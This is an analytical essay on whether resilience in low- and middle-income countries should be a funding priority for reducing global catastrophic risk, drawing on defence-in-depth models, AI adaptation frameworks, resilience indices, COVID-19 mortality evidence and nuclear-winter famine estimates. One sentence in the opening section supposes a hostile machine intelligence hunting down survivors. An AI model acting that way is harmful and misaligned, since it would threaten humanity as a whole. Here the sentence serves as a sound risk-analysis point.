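# Whether resilience in poorer countries should be a priority for reducing global catastrophic risk

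## The question and the ideas it uses

Governments, foundations and international bodies spend money to lower the risk of global disasters, such as pandemics, nuclear war, simultaneous harvest failures on several continents, and attacks that use artificial intelligence. They cannot pay for everything. Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars. It can fund disease surveillance in a low-income country, meaning the clinics, laboratories and reporting lines through which a health ministry learns early of deaths from an unusual cause. Or it can fund safety work at the source of a dangerous technology, such as research on how to keep an AI model from helping anyone design a pathogen. The money for this research would mostly go to one of the frontier states, the few countries where companies develop the most advanced AI, chiefly the United States and China.

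The choice involves deciding both whether to prevent disasters or limit their effects, and where to do that work. An argument for resilience doesn't by itself favour poorer countries, because both kinds of work can be done in rich and poor countries, although people tend to pair prevention with rich countries and resilience with poor ones. A laboratory in a low-income country may need better containment for the viruses it keeps, which is prevention. A donor can also fund resilience in a superpower. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks*, a post by an organisation that researches causes for philanthropists, describes a grant of $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, to study how the United States government could better detect and respond to threats from advanced AI.

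### Two kinds of risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious damage to human welfare worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, so existential risks are the extreme cases of global catastrophic risk. Usage varies, however. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, has used "global catastrophic risk" only for events bad enough to worsen humanity's course over the very long term, which makes the two terms much closer in meaning.

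The influenza pandemic of 1918 shows that saving many lives may barely change the chance of human extinction. By the figures Open Philanthropy cites, it killed 50 to 100 million people, or 3 to 5 per cent of everyone alive, but it does not seem to have threatened the progress of civilisation. If earlier warning and better nursing had halved the toll, 25 to 50 million more people would have lived, but the chance of extinction would have stayed about the same, because the disease was never going to kill everyone.

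Whether that matters depends on the funder's goal. A funder who wants to minimise expected deaths will count those millions in full. One who wants above all to protect humanity's long-term potential may be inclined to ignore any catastrophe that leaves enough survivors to rebuild. Open Philanthropy argues that even this second funder shouldn't ignore such catastrophes. For almost every risk, a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions is far more likely than extinction, and there is some chance that civilisation would never fully recover from it. The resulting danger to the long-term future may therefore be roughly as large as the danger from extinction events. To use invented numbers, if the lesser catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as extinction, and civilisation has a one in a hundred chance of failing to recover from it, the two contribute equally.

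The answer depends on that chance of failed recovery, which is hard to estimate from history. No war or epidemic in the twentieth century killed much more than 5 per cent of the world's population. The Black Death killed a larger share, but estimates differ. Open Philanthropy gives 17 to 45 per cent of humanity, while *Global catastrophic risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, gives about 10 per cent. Humanity recovered, but the plague came before the rapid scientific progress of the last few centuries, so the recovery is weak evidence about whether such progress would resume after an interruption.

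Two parts of the argument matter for poorer countries. First, it makes an exception for AI, where extinction may not be so much less likely than a lesser catastrophe, because a hostile machine intelligence, unlike a virus, could search for survivors. Second, Open Philanthropy thinks recovery might fail if the catastrophe falls hardest on the few regions strong in innovative science. On that reasoning, a million deaths in a low-income country would threaten the long-term future less than a million deaths around the leading universities. Many people will find this conclusion repellent, but it is hard to avoid if only long-term potential counts.

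There is also a weaker link between the two risks. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the literature on possible causes, finds it unclear whether nuclear war or a pandemic could plausibly cause human extinction, but argues that their likelihood and scale justify strong efforts against them anyway. It adds that a civilisation that handles such threats well will have more resources and be better able to coordinate when it faces a threat that could end it.

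### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 paper by the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, helps distinguish saving lives from preventing extinction. It divides the path to extinction into three stages, with a layer of defence at each. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe grows to a global scale once it has started. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

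If a terrorist group has an engineered virus, police can prevent an attack by breaking up the group. If the virus is released, health services can respond by tracing and isolating the first cases. If it spreads around the world, the last layer of defence is the people it has not reached: submarine crews, isolated peoples and people in well-stocked shelters.

To cause extinction a risk must get past every layer, so its probability is a product:

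p = c · g · e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery. Put c at 0.1, g at 0.5 and e at 0.01 (again invented numbers) and p comes to one in 2,000. Halve any of the three and p falls to one in 4,000. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a funder should look for the factor that money can halve most often. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and nobody can do much about it, so the money belongs in detecting and deflecting asteroids and in securing food for afterwards. Where all three layers have a decent chance of stopping the risk, they recommend paying for all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. That advice suits large budgets. A small donor may exhaust the budget before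 the first layer stops being the best buy.

The formula counts only extinction. A funder who also cares about deaths short of extinction needs a longer sum:

expected deaths = c · [(1 − g) · L + g · (1 − e) · G + g · e · N]

L is the number of people who die if the catastrophe stays local, G the number who die if it goes global and humanity survives, and N the population of the world. This treats extinction as the death of everyone alive and leaves out future generations. With the same probabilities, and with L at 1 million, G at 400 million and N at 8 billion, expected deaths come to about 24 million. Halving c or g brings them down to about 12 million. Halving e reduces the probability of extinction just as much, but brings expected deaths down only to about 22 million. Halving G brings them down to about 14 million but leaves p unchanged, because p does not depend on G.

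Much of what people mean by resilience in poorer countries lowers G. Oxygen in district hospitals, grain reserves and a working cold chain for vaccines all reduce deaths in a catastrophe that humanity would have survived anyway. Disease surveillance may also lower g, because an outbreak that a clinic catches early may never become global. How often that would happen depends on where dangerous outbreaks begin and how fast they spread. Safety work at the source aims to lower c, which reduces both deaths and the chance of extinction in the same proportion. This is an advantage for prevention, but resilience could still be the better use of money, because a dollar may lower G a lot and c hardly at all.

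Founders Pledge applies the three layers to AI and compares them to fire-prevention rules, alarms and extinguishers, and an evacuation plan. Prevention means stopping a dangerous system from being deployed, response means stopping a deployed system from gaining widespread power, and resilience means stopping a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. In practice, the organisation uses "resilience" more loosely, for anything that helps between the deployment of a dangerous system and the point at which it threatens humanity's existence. Its suggestions include ways to shut systems down, training to help officials withstand bribery and blackmail, a ban on using advanced AI to control nuclear weapons, and general disaster preparedness.

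It favours such work partly because few philanthropists fund it and the same measures help against several threats. Another reason is its prediction that competition between companies and states will make prevention increasingly difficult, though it gives no figures for this. It also assumes that resilience can build on existing practice in crisis management, which is fair for the US government but doubtful for a government with little such practice.

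### Adaptation to a technology

Writers on AI often call the same kind of work adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation changes society and takes as given what the technology can do and who has it. The paper contrasts this with "capability-modifying" interventions, which change the AI itself or people's access to it, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or offering it only through the developer's own servers. Climate policy makes the same distinction between mitigation, such as cutting emissions, and adaptation, such as building a sea wall.

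Bernardi and colleagues begin their case for adaptation with the falling cost of training AI models. Training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, according to an estimate the paper cites, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. As a capability gets cheaper, a rule that binds a handful of companies covers a smaller share of the people who have it. A small team with access to a model's trained parameters can also often remove its safeguards at little expense. These arguments apply to a fixed level of capability, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls on the most advanced models at any given time may remain feasible. They propose adaptation as a complement to such controls.

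They divide the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending someone a personally tailored message to trick them into giving something away. A company trains a general-purpose model that writes fluent, personal prose (development). The model becomes available to many people, including a criminal (diffusion). The criminal uses it to write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's files (initial harm). He sells weapon designs from the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and people die (impact).

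Capability-modifying interventions come before development or diffusion. Adaptation comes later, and takes one of three forms according to the step it precedes:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep the names and contact details of its staff off the internet, and the state can make it credible that phishers go to prison.
- Defence accepts that the messages will arrive and makes them less likely to work. The company trains its staff, installs software that flags suspicious mail, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
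- Remedy accepts that the criminal has got in and limits what follows. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. The government can make it less tempting for engineers to go and work for the foreign state, which may need their know-how to make sense of the drawings.

Each of these measures needs somebody able to carry it out, such as a firm with a security department, police who catch people, or a ministry that knows which engineers matter. Bernardi and colleagues recognise this. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses risks, works out possible responses, puts the best ones in place and measures whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep that cycle going, which depends partly on the technical, financial and institutional means of the organisations involved. But they write mostly of "society" in the singular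 and do not say how unevenly this capacity is spread across countries.

"Resilience" has several meanings, and a place can be resilient in one sense but not in another. A remote island that grows its own food might keep the human species alive through a pandemic, which is resilience as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mean it, yet have no official who could assess a threat from AI. A capital city might have excellent agencies but only three days' supply of food. In the broad sense that covers both kinds, resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock.

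### Which countries

Poorer countries are the low- and middle-income countries in the World Bank's classification, which sorts economies by national income per head. This very large group has for years included China, a leading country in AI, though few people think of China when they discuss the defences of poorer countries.

Even without China, the label covers countries that would cope with a disaster very differently. India, a lower-middle-income country, has large vaccine and software industries and a central government that can run programmes for hundreds of millions of people. The Democratic Republic of Congo, a low-income country, has little of any of these, and armed groups have fought over its eastern provinces for decades. If a plan requires a national agency to test AI models or patch the software of every power station, India could carry it out by giving it enough money and priority,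 but Congo would first have to create the agency. India is not better placed against every threat, however. Congolese health workers have faced more Ebola outbreaks than those of any other country, and hackers can't reach the records of a clinic that keeps them on paper.

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, make a related point about AI governance. They find that developing countries are diverging because infrastructure, capital and models are concentrated in a few places, foreign regulation puts pressure on them, and influence in international bodies is unequal. They sort these countries into types, one of which includes the island states of the Pacific and the Caribbean. Income is also an imperfect guide to survival. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions would fare in seven kinds of global catastrophe, lists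 isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government among the things that help, and finds no place that is resilient to everything.

### Three claims

People who say that resilience in poorer countries should be a priority may mean any of three things:

1. Poorer countries deserve some of the money and effort that goes into reducing global catastrophic risk.
2. They deserve more than they get now.
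3. They should come first, ahead of work in the frontier states.

These claims need different evidence. To show that poorer countries deserve some investment, one only needs to find a project there that belongs in a sensible portfolio. The case for defence in depth partly supports this, at least for large budgets. To show that they deserve more, one has to know what funders already spend and show that the next dollar would do more good there than where it would otherwise go. To show that they should come first, one has to compare their best projects with the best in the frontier states and find that they do more good over a large part of the budget, not just for the first few grants. A foundation that gives poorer countries 5 per cent of its budget, and becomes convinced that 8 per cent would be right, has accepted the first two claims and rejected the third.

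Money doesn't always do the most good where need is greatest, because the lack of trained staff and working institutions that leaves a country exposed can also limit what money achieves there. People who move from one claim to another usually start from need, and conclude that money should go first to the poorest countries because their defences are weakest. Neglect is a weak guide for the same reason. If few funders work in an area, that is some evidence that cheap opportunities remain there, which supports the claim that it deserves more money, but it could also mean that many funders looked and found little they could do.

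Some writers on AI governance argue that by 2030 most of the developing world will lack the institutions it would need to adapt to powerful AI that lacks safeguards. They conclude that better defences in the frontier states would not justify companies releasing such models to everyone. This argument is about release, not spending, so one can accept it and still reject the claim that poorer countries should come first. If those countries' defences cannot be ready in time, a funder might reasonably spend the money on tighter control of the models where they are developed.

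## How a country's resilience is measured

Nobody can observe a country's resilience before a disaster. A health ministry, for example, can't count the people its hospital beds would save in a future pandemic. Researchers who want to compare countries in advance therefore use indicators, which are things they can count, such as hospital beds, and have some reason to connect with resilience.

The method has two steps. A researcher first defines the capacity, such as the ability to treat a sudden wave of patients, and explains how it would reduce harm. She then chooses measurable proxies for it, such as beds per thousand people, the number of nurses and the supply of oxygen. If she wants a single score for each country, she must also decide how much each indicator counts. The usual score is a weighted average:

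S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the country's score on one indicator, from 0 to 100. Each w is that indicator's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

A country's rank can depend on how the indicators are weighted. Suppose country A scores 80 for its health system and 30 for its food reserves, while country B scores 40 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 55 to 50. If food gets two-thirds of the weight, B leads by about 53 to 47. Averaging also lets a high score offset a low one, so country A's health system raises its overall score even though hospitals can't feed people in a famine. For these reasons, some researchers publish the indicators separately and leave the weighting to the reader.

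### A framework for AI risks

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to advanced AI. AI companies test what a model can do before they release it, but the harm from a given capability also depends on where people use it. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals never update theirs.

The framework sorts indicators into three categories. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that predispose a society to harm. Coping capacity covers the means to respond and recover straight after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term. Gandhi and colleagues suggest many indicators for each, including these:

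| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people who use the internet | Hospital beds per head |
| Coping capacity | How widely organisations install security updates | Stockpiles of vaccines, drugs and equipment |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future cybersecurity staff | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

Widespread internet use counts against a country here, though it would count in the country's favour on most measures of development. Other vulnerability indicators apply to both kinds of attack, including national income per head, the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, and tax revenue as a share of the economy. Poor countries do badly on most of these by definition, so a vulnerability score that includes them can't be used as separate evidence that poverty makes countries vulnerable.

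Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, partly because they expected to find the data. But they struggled to get up-to-date figures, and they found no cybersecurity index with useful detail below the overall score. For the national health plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, they report a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave after comparing the plan with a NATO standard. They concluded that Australia could probably improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of purchases that could help someone make a weapon, and its training for chemical and biological attacks. They also found gaps in the government's own cybersecurity and in the cyber workforce.

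Researchers who assessed Australia's resilience could not say whether the country is resilient, because they had neither defined an adequate level of resilience nor collected the same data for other countries. They did not attempt an overall score. A high international rank may mean only that other countries are worse. Only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024, yet the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put the country in its top tier worldwide that year. Australia also ranked second in the world on safeguards for dangerous biological research, with a score of 50 per cent, although it did not require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

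Some of the proxies are weak too. The framework uses the number of developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals. Australia has 1.8 million, the nineteenth-highest total, but most programmers are not security specialists and a headcount favours large countries. Cyber incidents are even harder to interpret. About 30 per cent of Australian businesses with ten or more employees reported one, compared with an average of about 20 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Criminals may attack Australian firms more often, or the firms may be better at noticing attacks. A country where nobody looks for intrusions will appear safe because it will report very few.

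A trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo would face all of these problems and have much less data. Several comparisons for Australia rely on OECD averages, which leave out nearly all poorer countries.

### The test of COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index is one of the few indices of this kind that researchers have been able to check against a real catastrophe, because it first appeared in October 2019, weeks before COVID-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, helped to create it. The index scores 195 countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and political and other conditions that affect their risk. The first edition ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second.

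Both countries then lost many people, and early comparisons made the index look useless or even misleading. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths per million up to July 2020 with the index and with the Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization review of national health defences. If the scores were useful, deaths should have been lower where scores were higher, giving a clearly negative correlation on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlations were both positive, at 0.31 and 0.37. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) studied OECD countries and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*.

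These comparisons had serious flaws. Most of them used official death counts without correcting them, but a country needs laboratories and good records to count its dead. If two countries each lost 1,000 people per million, and the better-prepared one recorded 900 of those deaths while the other recorded 200, the better-prepared country would appear to have done four and a half times as badly. Age also distorted the comparisons, because COVID-19 killed mostly old people and the countries at the top of the index tend to have old populations. The virus also tended to reach high-scoring countries earlier, before doctors knew how to treat it.

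Researchers can account for uncounted deaths by estimating excess deaths, the number of people who died from any cause minus the number expected from earlier years. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* did this for the first wave. Of all the scores in the index, the one for detecting outbreaks was the most consistent predictor of deaths missing from the official count, which makes sense if most of those deaths were undiagnosed COVID-19. To correct for age, researchers compare a country's deaths with the number expected if people of each age had died at a standard rate for that age.

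The 2024 study *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* made the corrections one at a time. It compared countries' death rates 300 days after their first reported case, holding national income constant. The ratios below show how the death rate changed with each additional 10 per cent on the index. A ratio under 1 means better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

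| Deaths | Ratio | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, each extra 10 per cent on the index was associated with about 10 per cent fewer deaths. The range of uncertainty only just includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no link, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. The link was stronger at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84 (range 0.75 to 0.95).

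Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, also adjusted excess deaths for age and under-reporting. According to a summary on the GHS Index website, the great majority of countries with strong defences had lower death rates than less prepared countries. The team had a stake in the result because it included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and both people who wrote the index's 2021 report. However, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a similar reversal in the larger countries of the European Union plus Britain without correcting for either flaw. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the correlation had vanished, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Vaccines had arrived by then, so part of the change may reflect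 how quickly each country vaccinated people.

The evidence for the index is mixed. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and, after making their own adjustments, found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and rates of infection or fatality. Trust in government, trust in other people and low corruption were associated with fewer infections. The index is also a poor guide to how islands fared. *No Place to Hide?* cites figures of about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194 elsewhere, although islands generally score lower. Many islands closed their borders, which does not require many laboratories.

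*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) compares deaths from 2020 to 2024 in 59 countries with scores from the index's 2021 edition, which it treats as a measure of capacity before the pandemic. But those scores partly reflect how governments responded to COVID-19, so a match between them and deaths in 2020 does not show that the index predicted those deaths.

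The index seems to contain some information about how non-island countries will fare in a pandemic, but less than a ranking to the decimal point suggests. The corrections matter a great deal for poorer countries. Many weak health systems were unable to record the deaths that occurred, so anyone who relied on official deaths in 2020 could have concluded that weak health systems did little harm.

### Other hazards and the case against one ranking

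The review *No Place to Hide?* covers seven hazards in three groups. Nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts could darken the sky and ruin harvests. Cyberattacks, solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could shut down power grids and the industries that need them. Pandemics make up the third group. The review does not list AI as a separate hazard, though AI could make some of these more likely.

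The reviewers searched a database of academic work and kept 75 of the 3,200 records it returned. Invited specialists then added 77 documents from fields such as volcanology, where few people write in terms of global catastrophe. The reviewers listed factors that these sources connect with resilience, and included a factor even if only one source mentioned it and offered only theory. They also counted how often sources named each country as resilient or vulnerable, and added inferences of their own. Australia came out best, but a count of mentions partly measures how much attention a country has had, and the reviewers point out that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Uruguay has many of the same advantages, but hardly anyone has studied it from this angle.

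The reviewers list good government as a help against every group of hazards, and they take it to include democracy, low corruption, low inequality and a state able to carry out its decisions. They also list decentralisation repeatedly, because a country with many small grain stores and power plants does not fail all at once. Other factors help against one hazard but hurt against another. A large industrial base could produce emergency food if the sky darkened, but it usually depends on digital systems that a cyberattack could disable. An isolated country can keep out a virus, but it is far from help if its power grid fails.

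The reviewers also separate the factors a country can change from those it cannot. A country can't change its location, though a nuclear winter would probably be milder in the Southern Hemisphere. It can reduce corruption, store food, train health workers, practise running the grid by hand and, over a longer period, build up industry. The reviewers would start with good government, since it helps against every kind of catastrophe and has benefits in ordinary times. That advice suits a country's own citizens better than a foundation abroad, because a foundation can pay for a grain reserve but can't make a civil service honest.

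The reviewers refuse to combine all this into one ranking. They would have to decide, for instance, whether low inequality matters more than a domestic supply of fertiliser. They don't think the evidence can settle such questions, and they regard many of them as matters of value. They would accept separate scores for each hazard, and perhaps a combined score whose weights users could change.

The Global Governance Forum, a non-profit, publishes a single index of countries' exposure to catastrophic risk. Its report, *Putting Risk on the Agenda*, links low income to greater exposure through weak government and too little spending on health and skills. This link is plausible, but *No Place to Hide?* notes that several of the index's components, such as economic stability and education, closely follow national wealth. An index built this way will rank most poor countries near the bottom whatever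 the hazard.

Such a ranking can miss sources of resilience such as small farms. In many low-income countries, most farmers work a few acres with little bought fertiliser or pesticide. If grids failed across several continents, fertiliser plants would stop and large commercial farms would lose much of their harvest, but these small farms could be expected to produce about as much as they do now. Old equipment can also help, as it did when Russian attacks disrupted the digital controls of Ukraine's grid and its operators returned to manual control.

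But small farms also have low yields in good years, so there is less to spare when something else cuts the harvest. A large volcanic eruption could weaken the monsoon, which would put a country of small farms that depends on monsoon rain in great danger. The country would also have less money than rich countries to buy food as prices rose, and it may have very few hospital beds for a pandemic. Judging by its average score, a reader would think it moderately or very vulnerable to everything. That would be wrong for grid failure, and it wouldn't help anyone choose between a grain reserve and a hospital. Even a good national score for grid failure would be a poor guide to the capital, where people eat food that arrives by lorry.

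### From scores to spending

A funder choosing between projects needs to know where defences are weak and what a particular measure would achieve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls current efforts at resilience to AI risks "uneven and largely untested". It rates procedures for responding to cyber incidents as fairly mature and tools for detecting AI-generated content as immature. For most measures, it finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI risks.

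Offline backups let a hospital restore its records after an attack, whether or not the attacker had help from an AI model, and Bengio and colleagues cite research on disasters, climate and health that suggests resilience measures can reduce damage and speed recovery. But nobody has shown how much these measures would reduce the harm from more capable AI. Bengio and colleagues add that results depend on a community's language, wealth and institutions, so a training course that works for bank staff in Toronto may not help those in Kinshasa. They also note that knowing how prepared a society already is can help people design, pilot and evaluate such measures.

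The individual indicators are still quite useful to a funder, more so than their total. A funder can use them to find a specific gap, such as a region with no laboratory able to identify an unknown virus, and to rule out places where the gap has already closed. The results for pandemics also support the belief that many poorer countries have weak defences, which is part of the case for spending there.

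The 2024 comparison linked a 10 per cent higher score on the Global Health Security Index with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, but this does not show how much good it would do to spend money on raising scores. A country facing 100,000 deaths would not necessarily avoid 10,000 of them by raising its score that much. Countries with high scores also differ from the rest in ways that the study could not hold constant, and a country can raise its score without becoming safer. For example, a health ministry gets credit for having an emergency plan, which a consultant can write in a month. A low score also does not mean that improvement would be easy, since a country with no trained epidemiologists needs years to train them.

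A funder would learn more from a drill. Staff in a few districts could report a mock outbreak while someone times how long the report takes to reach the capital. The funder could then pay to fix whatever caused the delay, and run the drill again a year later.

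## Where the deaths would fall, and whether that decides the matter

People who think that poorer countries should come first often rely on an argument from vulnerability:

1. In many global catastrophes, most of the deaths would occur in poorer countries.
2. Resilience there would avert a good share of those deaths.
3. Equal lives count equally.
4. So resilience in poorer countries should be a priority.

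The first premise is weak evidence that poorer countries are more vulnerable. About five in six people live in low- and middle-income countries, so a disaster that killed people at random would cause most of its deaths there, even if every country were equally well defended. Measuring vulnerability requires comparing death rates, and whether a person in a poorer country runs a greater risk than a person in a rich one depends on the hazard.

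### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons would set cities on fire. If the fires were intense enough to lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, the soot would spread around the world and dim the sun for years. In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated the calories available in each country in the second year after the war, when stored food would have run out. They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, then used the resulting sunlight, temperature and rainfall to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and catches of sea fish.

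The five smaller scenarios assume a war between India and Pakistan. The largest assumes that the United States and its allies fight Russia, with attacks on China too.

| Soot (millions of tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
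| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column is out of a 2010 world population of 6.7 billion. The figures are based on the assumptions that all international food trade stops, that people eat half of the animal feed humans can digest while livestock get the other half, and that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and the rest nothing. Dividing the food this way keeps deaths as low as possible without trade.

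Cold does the most damage to farming in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where many rich countries lie. On the same assumptions about trade and feed, the food available in the second year would change as follows:

| | 27 million tonnes | 47 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | +3% | −18% | −65% |
| Pakistan | +22% | −16% | −84% |
| China | −60% | −82% | −100% |
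| Russia | −81% | −89% | −99% |
| United Kingdom | −27% | −72% | −94% |
| United States | −33% | −79% | −99% |

India's small gain comes from people eating animal feed, but Pakistan would have about 18 per cent more food in that scenario even if its livestock kept all their feed. The figures for both countries cover only the change in climate, not the bombing, which would wreck farms, roads and ports. Even so, people in Britain would lose a larger share of their food than people in India in all three scenarios. Australia would do best, because its wheat would suffer little from the cooling.

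In the larger wars, most of the deaths would still be in poorer countries, because so many people live there. High-income countries had about 1.2 billion people in 2010. Even if all of them starved in the largest scenario, more than three-quarters of the famine deaths would occur elsewhere. This calculation counts China, one of the countries where the cold does most harm, as a poorer country.

The toll in the smaller wars depends heavily on the assumption about trade. The modellers calculate that stopping trade in 2010, with normal harvests and no war, would have left 5.2 per cent of people, about 350 million, without enough food. That is more than in the smallest war scenario, where people eat some of the animal feed. Many poor countries are therefore threatened less by cold damage to their own crops than by the loss of imports from countries such as Russia and the United States, which would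 lose much of their harvest and keep the rest. The modellers expect countries in Africa and the Middle East to suffer severely for this reason. If the world shared its food evenly, the harvest after the smallest war would feed everyone. The harvest after the largest war between India and Pakistan would do so too if households also wasted no food and people ate all the crops now fed to animals.

All of these estimates assume that the soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about whether it would. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, reports that estimates range from nuclear winter being impossible to it being guaranteed, depending on how much of a modern city would burn. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, have calculated much milder effects. Jehn objects that outsiders can't easily get the data and code to check those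 calculations, but acknowledges that the research predicting severe effects comes from a small number of people, many of whom use the same modelling data.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) traces the split to the scientists' employers. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because an attacker whose own harvests would fail afterwards can't credibly threaten a first strike. That is a good reason to check the laboratories' work independently, but it isn't evidence about how well concrete cities would burn. The two sides largely agree that the planet would cool if a lot of soot rose high enough.

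The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress, does not settle the dispute. The reviewers did no modelling of their own and did not estimate the damage from any particular war. They found that uncertainty builds up at each step from the explosion to the food supply, and that it is especially large for the fires and for how people would react. They also proposed smaller wars for future research. Their large exchange has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the largest scenario above, partly because they think a country is more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. They want several teams to run the same scenarios through different models. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027. For now, the famine figures are best read as estimates of what would happen if that much soot rose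 and trade stopped, and they give little indication of how likely either is.

The modellers also left out most of what farmers and governments might do in response. Jehn cites research which finds that if trade continued and people adapted quickly, they could prevent many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths. People could move crops to places where they would still grow, farm seaweed, build simple greenhouses and produce protein from microbes in tanks. Jehn wrote the review with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation that develops such foods and so has an interest in their success. The first trials of plants under nuclear-winter light are still under way. Jehn also cites work suggesting that low-income countries might lack access to the new foods, and face malnutrition unless trade continued and they received a lot of aid.

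### What COVID-19 did

The pandemic gives a real death toll to compare, though an incomplete one. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, put excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, with more than half in lower-middle-income countries. India alone accounted for 4.74 million, though the true number could be anywhere from 3.3 to 6.5 million. Global Issues' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022) gives the World Health Organization's split by income, which can be set beside each group's approximate share of the world's people:

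| | Share of excess deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 15% | 16% |
| Middle-income countries | 81% | 75% |
| Low-income countries | 4% | 9% |

On these figures, people in rich countries died at about the average rate, and people in the poorest countries died at less than half that rate. The middle-income figure includes China, which kept the virus out almost completely during the period covered and only gave up its strict controls at the end of 2022. Without China, the death rate in middle-income countries would be about a third higher, and well above the rate in rich ones.

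Other estimates also show that middle-income countries did worst. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review covering 79 countries, pooled national results and found about 150 excess deaths per 100,000 people in upper-middle-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 76 in high-income countries. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* reports the highest regional rate, about 270, in central and eastern Europe and central Asia, followed by 199 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The high-income region had 90. Bulgaria had the highest rate of any country, followed by Lesotho in southern Africa.

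The low figure for the poorest countries has two obvious explanations, which are the ages of their people and the state of their records. Suppose a virus kills 5 per cent of the people over 65 whom it infects and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. In a rich country where a fifth of the people are over 65, about 1,080 of every 100,000 infected people die. Now take a poor country where only 4 per cent are over 65, and where worse care doubles the risk of death at every age. It loses about 590 per 100,000. The poor country seems much safer, although an infected person of any given age is twice as likely to die there. (The numbers are invented.)

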